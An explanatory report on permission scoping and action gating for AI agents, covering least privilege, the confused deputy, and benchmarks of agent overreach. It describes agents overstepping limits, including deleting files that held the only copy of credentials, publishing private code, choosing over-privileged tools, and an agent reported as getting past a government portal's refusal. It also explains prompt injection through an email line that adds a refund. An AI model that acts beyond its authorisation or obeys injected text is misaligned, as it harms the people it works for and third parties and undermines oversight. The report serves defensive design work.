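# Permission scoping and action gating for AI agents embedded in larger products

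## Ability, permission and authorisation in an embedded agent

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools for looking things up or changing things outside the model. Companies build agents into products that people already use, such as email clients, code editors and the software that runs a shop. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take action.

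What an embedded agent can do depends partly on the model's skill and partly on the access the product's designers give it. Designers limit that access in two ways. Permission scoping limits in advance which operations the agent can perform, on which objects, in what amounts and for how long. An action gate checks an action the model proposes before it is executed, then allows it, refuses it or asks someone. Much of the vocabulary for both comes from computer security, and some of it dates from the 1970s.

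### One refund, from request to database

A shop might put a support agent into the software its staff use. The agent can read orders, search the support mailbox, send email and issue refunds. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked. A clerk opens the complaint and types an instruction telling the agent to refund the kettle on order 4417 and let her know.

The harness, which is the software around the model, gathers the text the model will read, including the company's standing instructions, the clerk's request, the customer's email and a description of each tool with the fields it takes. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names the order-reading tool and gives the number 4417. So far the model has only produced text, and nothing has happened outside it. The harness parses that text, attaches a credential (a secret token that the order service accepts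 as proof of who is calling) and sends the request. The order service checks the token, looks up the order in the shop's database and returns the record, which the harness adds to the model's context. The model then proposes a refund of £38. The harness handles this request the same way, but this time the database changes and money leaves the shop's account. A last tool call emails the customer, and the model reports to the clerk.

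The order service receives the refund request, which is well-formed and carries a valid token. The token establishes that the support agent is calling, but not that the clerk asked for this refund. Surapani and colleagues distinguish this identity check, which they call authentication, from authorisation, because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for the request it sends.

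A principal is a party whose authority the agent uses or who answers for that use. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals of an agent system in five layers, all of which are present in the shop example. The clerk is the user. The shop is the deploying company, which picks the model, writes the standing instructions, issues the credential and sets the refund policy. The main agent plans the work and proposes tool calls. It may start a sub-agent, for example to read a forty-message email thread and return a summary. The tool endpoints (the order service, the mailbox and the payment system) carry out the requests.

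The user and the company may permit different things. A clerk may ask for a refund that shop policy forbids, and the shop may expose a tool that the clerk has no right to use, so a refund needs the agreement of both. Authority should only shrink as agents delegate tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent delegating part of a task pass on only the strict subset of access that the part requires, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a new agent's authority be, in general, a subset of its parent's. The sub-agent that summarises the thread can therefore read the thread but not use the refund tool.

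### Three sets of operations

Let $C$ be the model's ability: every operation it could carry out if nothing stopped it. The letter comes from "capability", the usual word in AI research, but in computer security a capability is a kind of access token, so "ability" is the safer term. Let $P$ be the agent's permissions: every operation the system will carry out if the agent asks. Let $A$ be the authorisation: every operation that the principals have agreed to for this task. Then

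$$\text{direct reach} = C \cap P, \qquad \text{excess} = (C \cap P) \setminus A.$$

Suppose the shop gave the agent the same service account as its back-office software, and that this account opens twelve operations.

| Operations | In P? | In C? | In A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order; issue a refund; send an email | yes | yes | yes |
| Search the mailbox; change a delivery address; cancel an order | yes | yes | no |
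| Import a price list; import a supplier catalogue; replace the tax table; replace the shipping rates; post a stock count; correct the ledger | yes | no | no |

The model fails at the six operations in the bottom row because each requires a long input file in the shop's own format, which the model gets wrong. That leaves six operations in its direct reach. The kettle refund needs three of those, so the excess is three.

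Operations can also fall outside the table. The model could write a correct request to delete a customer's account, but the service would reject it because the account the shop gave the model does not have permission to delete customer accounts. Deletion is therefore in $C$ but outside $P$. If the shop had forgotten to connect the refund tool, the refund would be in $A$, but the agent could not issue it and the task would fail.

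The table simplifies by setting the authorisation equal to what the task needs. *Ajar* (2026), a method for scoring the defences around agents, separates the calls a task needs from those that are authorised but unnecessary, and counts only calls outside both groups as excess. If the clerk would be happy for the agent to look for an earlier complaint about the same kettle, the mail search moves into $A$ and the excess falls to two.

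*Ajar* also weights each excess call by the harm it could do. Say the mail search gets a weight of 3, since the mailbox holds every customer's letters, and the other two operations get 1 each. A defence that blocks only the mail search then reduces the number of excess calls from three to two, but the weighted share left open falls from 100% to 40%. A separate score records how many of the required calls get through, since a defence that blocked every call would otherwise look perfect.

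The count of three also depends on how finely we divide the operations. The table lists "issue a refund" as one item. If we divide refunds by order and amount, $A$ contains a single refund, £38 on order 4417, while $P$ contains a refund on every order in the shop.

An action outside $A$ is overreach, whether or not it does harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found overreach in 19.2% of its test runs. In the paper's opening example, a woman asks an agent to suggest which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete. The agent returns the list after archiving several threads and deleting some promotions. This is overreach even though she loses nothing she wanted, because she asked only for suggestions. Her mail system allowed the deletions because the agent had permission to delete mail.

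### Authority beyond direct reach

Direct reach covers what the agent can make the software do in a single call, but not what other programs and people do as a result. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the difference with two subjects, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, although his permissions have not changed. His authority comes from Alice's permissions to read the file and to talk to Bob, together with her behaviour.

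The support agent is often in Bob's position. It has no permission to ship goods, but suppose a warehouse program watches a mailbox and books a dispatch for every message in a certain format. Because the agent can send email, it can get a kettle shipped by writing to that mailbox. A manager who acts on any message from the support address extends the agent's authority in the same way. A reviewer who reads only the list of twelve operations will miss both paths.

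Miller and Shapiro describe how tightly a reviewer can bound authority. Using permissions alone, the reviewer traces everything the agent can send a message to, then everything those recipients can affect, and so on. For any given effect, the answer is a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Knowing how the parties behave tightens the bound. If the warehouse program rejects every sender except the purchasing system, for example, the reviewer can rule out that path. The reviewer can learn this by reading the program's code, but the manager has no code to read, so "maybe" is often the best available answer for paths that run through people.

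### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sets out eight design principles for shared computers. The principle of least privilege holds that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit after someone misuses a privilege. The paper also recommends denying access by default and granting only what someone can justify, because people soon complain when they are wrongly refused access, while a mistaken grant may go unnoticed. For the kettle refund, least privilege means cutting $P$ from twelve operations to three.

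Organisations rarely limit software to the permissions it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which used 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, of which 99.8% held more than they needed. These figures describe ordinary software, which is easier to scope than an agent because its developers know in advance what it is for. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with Android apps. The developer of a single-purpose app can choose its permissions before anyone installs it, but an agent's task depends on what the user asks for. In the paper's example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on one numbered issue in a code repository, and then to summarise the same issue. Commenting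 requires write access to one text box, while summarising requires no write access.

*SkillScope* (2026), a system for limiting the add-on packages that extend agents, therefore defines excess relative to the user's request, so an action can be legitimate under one request and excessive under another. A fixed set of permissions cannot adapt to these changes. Suppose the shop wants the agent to handle refunds, address changes and cancellations. Each job needs three operations: read the order, make the one change, and email the customer. The smallest fixed set that covers all three jobs has five operations, two of which are excess for any given job, so least privilege for the product as a whole still leaves the agent over-privileged on every task. The principle is also ambiguous. Miller and Shapiro point out that it might mean least permission or least authority, and they consider the difference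 enormous. An agent whose five operations do not include shipping can still cause kettles to be shipped if it can email the warehouse program, so its authority is wider than its permissions.

Complete mediation is Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that the system must check every access to every object. They were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the rights may have changed since. For an agent, the natural place for the check is the tool call, as Surapani and colleagues argue. A single approval at the start of a session does not satisfy the rule.

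The harness must also be able to identify the action it is checking. A call to a refund tool includes an order number and an amount, so a rule about refunds can match it. If the shop instead gave the agent a browser to operate the refund page, the harness would handle a stream of clicks and keystrokes, and the rule would have nothing to match. Christodorescu and colleagues describe one solution, a research system called ceLLMate, which applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to the web server, because refunds are identifiable there.

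### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. On a Unix computer, for example, a program asks to open a file by name without presenting a credential, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under.

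Two Unix commands show different ways to give a program access to files. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names. The program must be able to open any file the user might have named, so it runs with all of the user's authority over files. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat` already open. `cat` needs only those two open files, as Miller and Shapiro observe, but Unix still gives it the rest of the user's authority.

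The support agent resembles `cp` in that its harness attaches the same token to every call, no matter which principal the call is for, and the model never chooses whose authority to use.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what this can lead to. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler wrote usage statistics to a file there, so the company had given it a licence to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. SYSX also held the company's billing records, and a user who had come across the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing records were lost.

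Hardy argues that the compiler was a confused deputy because it ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the company that licensed it. It could not specify which authority to use for a given file. He rejects making the compiler refuse every file in SYSX, because some users have legitimate access to that directory. He also rejects giving it a list of sensitive files, because the list would have to grow whenever somebody added one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the company added the licence.

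His remedy is a capability in the security sense, a reference that both names a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without rights to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

An agent that reads other people's text is open to a looser form of the same trick. Prompt injection is text that someone puts in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions instead of its principals'. It works because a language model takes in the clerk's request and the customer's email as one stream of text, and current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data within it. An email about a cracked kettle could end with a line telling the assistant to refund order 9021 as well. If the model complies, the order service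 receives a stranger's request with the shop's own token. Surapani and colleagues treat injection as a way round authorisation, in which the agent uses the user's authority to act on text from a tool endpoint.

How much of Hardy's remedy applies to language models is debatable. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and damage of prompt injection, because a language model is "inherently confusable". That seems right about the model. A token that covers only order 4417 would still block the refund on 9021, however confused the model was, but it would not block an inflated refund on 4417. The agent also cannot ignore everything it reads, because its work includes following instructions it finds along the way.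 Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of tool documentation, which is useful only if it changes an agent's behaviour. In the shop, the agent learns from the customer's email that the kettle is cracked.

### What a model test can settle

Developers estimate $C$ by giving a model tasks and counting how many it completes. This can underestimate $C$, because a success shows that the model can perform the operation, but a failure may only mean that it needed a different prompt or a better harness. These tests do not measure $P$, which the product's designers set when they choose the tools and issue the credentials. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, distinguishes a machine's abilities from its licence to use them in a particular place. A machine that can run a warehouse on its own has the same abilities in a care home, but it may not be licensed to use them there. *The Loss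 of Control Playbook* (2025) makes the same distinction for AI systems generally. A model that is able to correspond by email cannot do so until someone connects it to a mail system.

Instructions to the model do not set $P$ either. A standing instruction not to cancel orders may well change how often the agent tries to cancel them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) classes such instructions as useful for steering the agent but not as an enforceable boundary. Training has the same limit. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model correctly refuses 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the remaining 1%, and that nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a rule.

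The excess of three in the shop depends on the model being bad at long files, so a designer who wants a bound that holds for any model should leave out $C$ and use $P \setminus A$, which is nine. A stronger model could raise the excess from three to nine with no change to the settings. In some cases an attacker could too, by putting into an email the price list that the model is unable to write. David C advises designers to assess injection as if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

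*Agent libOS* (2026), an experimental runtime for agents, keeps separate records of the agent's access rights and of a limit on what the current task may do. The host system sets this limit, which cannot widen as the agent delegates work. An operation must be allowed by both the access rights and the task limit. Someone still has to translate the clerk's instruction, "refund the kettle and let her know", into such a limit, and the instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may search the mailbox.

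## How often agents act outside what they were asked to do

A clerk who tells a new colleague to refund the kettle and tell the customer does not expect him to cancel the order too, even if the colleague's login allows it. If a model understood requests this well, the shop could connect all twelve operations and trust the model to use only three. In 2026 several research teams tested whether agents could be trusted in this way. They gave agents tasks in which they could take actions nobody had asked for, and counted the runs in which they did.

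### AuthorizationBench

Zhang and colleagues measured the 19.2% overreach rate on AuthorizationBench, their set of 286 tasks. They began with 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, gathered from online forums, news reports, policy documents and research papers. They turned each case into a task that an agent can carry out with simulated services, then made 242 variants by changing one feature at a time, such as the setting or the damage the extra action would do.

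Each task has an authorisation contract containing the principal's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that the instruction does not cover. In one task, a principal asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a programming forum, but the contract lists posting from the principal's account as out of bounds. The agent publishes sensitive code in a forum reply and then reports the correct fix. Completion and overreach are scored separately, so this run counts as both.

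The benchmark counts a run as overreach if the agent takes at least one action from a list of unauthorised actions. It probably misses some overreach, because it doesn't count unauthorised actions missing from the list.

The simulated services do not block the listed actions, because the test is meant to observe whether the model restrains itself. An agent can always finish the task by authorised means. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses any listed action the agent proposes, but doesn't explain the limits unprompted.

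Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. They ran each model in three harnesses at low and high reasoning effort (roughly, how much it works through before acting). With one run per task, the 24 configurations produced 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results. A person labelled 100 runs without seeing that model's verdicts, and the two agreed about overreach in 97 of them.

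Agents overreached in every configuration. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at high effort, both in OpenAI's harness. Task completion rates did not predict how often models overreached; both of these models completed about 95% of their tasks. Across all models, agents overreached in 19.1% of the runs they completed and in about the same share of the runs they did not complete. In one failed run, a user asked for the quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace, but Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the running processes, searched directories outside the workspace and read a private finance file before it ran out of steps.

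More reasoning did not reliably lower the rate, which was 19.3% overall at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Across the twelve pairs of model and harness, the change ranged from a fall of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.6, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Whether the extra action would do direct harm also made little difference. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in that, agents overreached in 17.9% of runs where the action would do harm and 20.8% where it would not, a gap that could be chance. A safety test that counts only direct harm would miss the 36.6% of the benchmark's overreach that came from tasks without it.

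### Ordinary pressure and hostile text

Research on agent security has focused on attacks such as prompt injection. AuthorizationBench also includes ordinary circumstances that can lead an agent to exceed its instructions. The permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or an item that looks urgent may appear next to the one the principal mentioned. Someone without authority may describe an extra step as reasonable. In the shop, the customer's email thread might contain a second complaint about a toaster, and the agent might refund the toaster too.

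Zhang and colleagues built 87 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task puts pressure on the agent through malicious text and the other through ordinary circumstances. All four models tested overreached more often under pressure from ordinary circumstances.

| Model | Overreach with malicious text | Overreach under ordinary pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.2% | 25.1% |
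| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.5% | 21.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.9% | 28.7% |
| All four | 17.6% | 23.5% |

The gap is statistically significant overall and for every model except GLM 5.3. A plausible explanation is that developers have trained models to distrust text that looks like an attack, and a toaster complaint doesn't look like one. The result doesn't show that injection is less dangerous, because the benchmark uses fixed malicious texts and real attackers can adapt theirs.

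Agents that asked the user something before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This is still a correlation, and an agent that notices a boundary may be more likely both to ask about it and to respect it. If so, forcing a careless agent to ask would achieve less than the figures suggest. The simulated user was also always available and refused every listed action an agent proposed, which a busy person would do less reliably. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real principals before anyone treats asking as the cause.

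### Stating the limits in the prompt

The clerk could instead spell out the limits in the request. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of doing this. Its benchmark, OverEager-Gen, gives coding agents harmless jobs with chances to do more than they were asked. In one scenario, a user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the company's production credentials. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five files when running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

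The researchers wrote two versions of the prompt for each of 76 scenarios, identical except for a block stating the scope of the user's consent. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

| Model running in Claude Code | Overreach with scope stated | Overreach with scope removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

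GLM-4.6 overreached in none of the 76 scenarios when the prompt included the block stating what the agent may touch, and in 13 when the block was removed. A benchmark that includes such a list therefore tests whether the agent can follow it, not whether the agent can work out the limits of "refund the kettle and let her know", as most users leave it to do. A developer could test an agent with the scope stated, see no overreach and ship a product whose users never state it.

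The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand. In a larger set where they also randomly varied the wording, files and other features, removing the scope statement raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. The MiniMax result was also unstable, at 21.1% in the first run and 6.6% in a repeat with a different random seed.

A scope statement is easy to add, and on this evidence a product should include one. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested how well agents follow written rules when a task pushes them to break those rules. The tools were described in the format of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each of the 200 tasks was designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its role. Some named the forbidden operation, some only implied it, and others included a claim of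 special authority or began with an innocent request.

Uppala compared three arrangements. In the first, the model saw both permitted and forbidden tools with no guidance. In the second, it saw the same tools along with a written list of those it could use and a ban on using the rest. In the third, a proxy (a program between the agent and its tools) removed the forbidden tools from the tool list before the model saw it.

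| Model | No guidance | Written allowlist | Filtering proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The figures are the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool. The zeros follow from the design, since the proxy also rejects any call to a tool outside the agent's role, even if the model names a tool it hasn't seen. The written list helped every model, but by very different amounts, and an operator could not have predicted that it would work well for Llama and badly for Qwen. Claude Haiku 4.5 was especially susceptible to claims of rank. When a task opened with a line such as "I'm the CFO", it chose a forbidden tool in 96% of cases without guidance and 22% with the written list.

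These rates probably exaggerate the problem. Uppala's main test forced the model to call a tool, so it could not decline. In a separate test that allowed declining, Claude Haiku 4.5, with only the written list to guide it, made no tool call for 99 of 100 requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on only 13. All three models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Uppala tested only one wording of the rule.

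The filtering proxy added about 1.5 milliseconds per request in a test on one machine and refused no authorised calls. On ordinary permitted tasks, however, Qwen succeeded 48.6% of the time with the filter and 60.7% with the written list, while Llama did better with the filter. Filtering also doesn't prevent misuse of the tools that remain, so an agent that needs the refund tool for the kettle can still use it to refund the toaster.

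### How much depends on the harness

Choosing a cautious harness may reduce overreach. Qu and colleagues found that, across the full OverEager-Gen set of 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% in Claude Code, 10.4% in Google's Gemini CLI, 5.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. They attribute the low rate in OpenHands to the harness stopping to ask before it continues.

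*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by much of the same team, found the opposite ranking. It tested five models in the same four harnesses, with 500 runs for each of the 20 combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 42.8% of runs in OpenHands and 19.6% in Claude Code. Averaged over the five models, OpenHands had the highest rate, at 36.2%. Agents overreached in 19.51% of all 10,000 runs, and rates for individual combinations ranged from 4.8% to 57.2%.

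SNARE searches for situations in which a given agent overreaches. It sorts scenarios into 120 groups, one for each pairing of 24 kinds of overreach with five ways in which the prompt or files can express consent. For every group it keeps a probability distribution over the unknown overreach rate, starting from $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, which treats all rates as equally likely. If $k$ of the first $n$ runs in a group produce overreach, the distribution becomes

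$$\text{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k).$$

A group with three overreaches in four runs therefore has an estimated average rate of 4/6, and a group with none in four has 1/6. Before each batch of runs, the program draws a random value from every group's distribution and favours the groups with the highest draws. This standard method, called Thompson sampling, returns to productive groups while still occasionally trying the others. A quota guarantees each kind of overreach at least 15 of the 500 runs, which leaves only 140 for the search to allocate. The program also adds one or two small nudges to the prompt or the files before each run.

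Qu and colleagues call the results elicitation rates because they measure how often SNARE can bring about overreach. The steering may have added little, since the rate did not rise as the search went on. The scoring rule probably added more, because it counts any file that appears in or disappears from the workspace, including changes the user would have accepted. The earlier benchmark did not count all of these. The two studies also handled the harnesses' secondary models differently and used different versions of some main models. Any of these differences could help explain why OpenHands moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

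AuthorizationBench's results don't fit either ranking. Average overreach rates in its three harnesses, one of which is OpenHands, were between 18.1% and 19.7%. Individual models still varied between harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, overreached in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. The evidence supports testing the exact combination of model and harness that a product will use, rather than choosing a harness because it scored well with another model or on another benchmark.

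### Reports from ordinary use

These percentages don't measure how often deployed agents overreach. AuthorizationBench is based on cases where agents had already failed, and every task includes some pressure. OverEager-Gen includes only scenarios where a careless agent would do more than a careful one. A shop's queue is mostly routine requests, so its rate could be far lower. On the other hand, AuthorizationBench runs last about five minutes, so they would miss problems that build up over days of work.

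User reports give some idea of what happens outside these tests. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about agents from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. With the help of a language model, they identified 6,623 instances in which an agent handled delegated work in a way the user did not expect. They sorted these into 23 categories.

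In 15.7% of the instances, the agent misjudged the limits of its autonomy. These included agents working outside the task (7.5% of all instances) and taking consequential steps without asking (4.2%). The opposite complaint, that an agent asked when it should have carried on, made up 1.2%. Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) and running on without making progress (15.4%) were each more common than any of these three behaviors.

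These figures are shares of complaints, so they do not measure how likely a task is to go wrong. People post about what annoys or alarms them, and they cannot post about what they miss. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five categories using written scenarios. How often a category appeared on Reddit barely correlated with how many of its raters had experienced it. Participants also considered the more severe failures harder to notice. If they are right, those failures will be underrepresented in complaints.

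In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching Australian health spending for an internal evaluation requested information from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website that publishes health statistics. The site refused the request. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent got round the restriction on 18 June. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and notified the responsible Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by writing to a public mailbox.

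Accounts of the incident differ on what the agent did. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, says it also wrote files to an internal server, which OpenAI's published account does not confirm. Both sides say there is no evidence that the agent reached patient records. TechRadar reported that three other government systems might have been affected, while officials in BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* described the agent's contact with three other sites as authorised access to public information. Nobody has published the technical method, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agent exploited a flaw or found files that the site had left accessible.

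None of these reports mentions hostile text. The agent had a legitimate reason for its search and met an ordinary obstacle, much like the pressures in AuthorizationBench. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, OpenAI responded with stronger isolation, restricted internet access and additional monitoring for similar evaluations, all of which work from outside the model.

### The case for training restraint

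Outside controls cannot express everything a principal means. The clerk's request requires an email to the customer, so the shop must let the agent send one. A rule can fix the recipient, but it would be hard to write a rule that allows a polite apology and forbids a promise of free delivery for life. In one AuthorizationBench task, a performer asks the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of past shows. The AI agent could send either the dates alone or the full records, including guest lists, in a single email to the same person. Even people and judging models that can see the whole run can disagree about such cases. When an agent sent the dates with the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo, the human annotator called it overreach and the judging model did not.

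Settings chosen in advance can also permit more than the user intended. Mint describes how Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for technology reviewer Matt Robb's keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb had thought Muse would still ask him about offers, but later realised that he had set its permission to "Always". Because that setting allowed the sale, Muse would have asked him only if it had judged that it should.

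An agent's restraint therefore matters most among the actions a system permits, and one measurable part of it is whether the agent uses more access than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 simulated scenarios. Each gives the agent six tools that could each complete the task, three with narrow privileges and three with broader ones. For example, to look up one appointment, an agent could use a tool that reads the calendar or one that opens the user's whole workspace, including email and files.

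Let $U_i$ be the set of sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out at step $i$, and let $p(t)$ be the privilege level of tool $t$. Choosing a tool $h$ is over-privileged if

$$\text{some } t \in U_i \text{ has } p(t) < p(h).$$

This is less serious than overreach, because the agent is allowed to use all six tools. In the shop, the equivalent would be exporting every order just to read number 4417.

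Six of the eleven models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models did this much more often when the narrow tools failed with temporary faults unrelated to privileges, such as lost connections. In these tests, GPT-5.2 chose an over-privileged tool first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in another 35 after trying two, although a third narrow tool was still available.

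Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not fix its tendency to choose tools with more privileges than a task needs. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with an existing method for teaching agents to reject harmful tasks. The models' scores for harmful behaviour fell sharply, from 67.4% to 10.5% for Ministral-8B and from 41.9% to 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Over-privileged choices fell only slightly for Ministral-8B, from 68.8% to 62.5%, and rose for Qwen2.5-7B, from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, since a task such as looking up an appointment is harmless whichever tool the agent uses. Written instructions to prefer narrow tools and retry before escalating reduced over-privileged choices, but they worked less well once the narrow tools began to fail.

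The researchers then trained models directly on choosing privileges. They started with worked examples that compared what each tool could reach and distinguished temporary errors from real limitations. They then trained the models with rewards on simulated tasks. Models received the highest reward for finishing with a narrow tool. Escalating was acceptable after a serious attempt with the narrow tools, but going straight to a broad tool received the heaviest penalty.

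After this training, Qwen3-8B made over-privileged choices in 27.0% of scenarios, compared with 64.9% in the main test. A version of the smaller Qwen3-4B that reasons before it acts made them in 18.9%. The training reduced general ability only slightly. Qwen3-8B's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 81.55% to 81.27%, and the largest loss on any of the three tests was about three points, for Qwen3-4B on a test of tool use.

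So restraint is partly trainable, and with better restraint, fewer bad calls would reach an action gate. It is unclear how far this result extends, because Yang and colleagues trained only small Qwen3 models and used training scenarios with the same design as the test scenarios, although none appeared in both. They also did not test whether the trained models stay restrained when an attacker gives them instructions. Even after training, Qwen3-8B chose excess privileges more often than GPT-5.2 did without it, so the method may add less to a model that is already fairly cautious.

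## Limiting the tools, operations and arguments an agent can use

Even a well-trained model will sometimes propose a call nobody asked for, and permission scoping determines whether the system can carry it out. The shop can limit five things: the tools shown to the model, the operations it can call, the arguments it can pass, the data that comes back and when the permission ends.

### Tools, operations and arguments

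The coarsest limit is on which tools the agent can use. If the clerk only wants a summary of a complaint, the harness can leave the refund tool out of the descriptions it gives the model. The harness also has to reject calls to that tool, as Uppala's filtering proxy did, because a hidden tool may still run if the agent calls it (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026, *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*).

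Many products may check little more than whether a tool is on the agent's list. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default did not check whether each call was authorised.

A single tool can contain several operations. An order tool might read, change and cancel orders, but the kettle refund only requires reading them. Web services often separate operations with OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without revealing the password. The service defines scopes, each of which allows a group of operations, and the user approves the scopes that the program requests.

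Scopes usually don't restrict arguments. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can check whether the agent may make transfers, but it never learns the amount or recipient the user requested. In their simulations, calls that changed either one passed the scope check every time.

Finer scopes, such as one for transfers up to $500, help only partly. The number of scopes multiplies with every argument, and some values, such as a quarter of an account's balance at the time of a transfer, do not exist when the user grants permission. A general spending limit can also permit payments the user did not authorise. As Sharma and colleagues note, a limit of $500 does not entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

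### Returned data and expiry

An agent can do harm with read access too. When looking for one complaint, it can read the whole mailbox in a few calls, far more than a clerk would open for the same task. All of that text enters the model's context, so private details can end up in a reply and an injected instruction can influence the next call.

Millstone and colleagues limit the data an agent receives by placing a proxy between the agent and the service. Before a call, the proxy can narrow the query or cap the number of records. After the call, it can drop records, remove fields and mask text that matches a pattern. The shop could use such a proxy to limit mailbox searches to the current customer's messages, return at most ten of them and remove card numbers.

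The researchers tested the proxy with four models on simulated versions of Jira, which tracks software issues, and ServiceNow, which handles IT support requests. They ran 3,621 trials. A trial failed if protected data entered the model's context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%.

The agents also became less useful. When the researchers scored usefulness separately from safety, agents fulfilled 79.1% of requests without the proxy and 60.9% with it. The share of runs that were both safe and useful rose by 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). Many of the answers the proxy prevented were therefore ones the data's owner would not have wanted the agents to give.

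Some information still got through. In four answers, the model reconstructed an exact protected value that had never entered its context. In another trial, an agent learned about hidden records from the number of filtered rows. The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the design, and nobody has yet reported an independent test.

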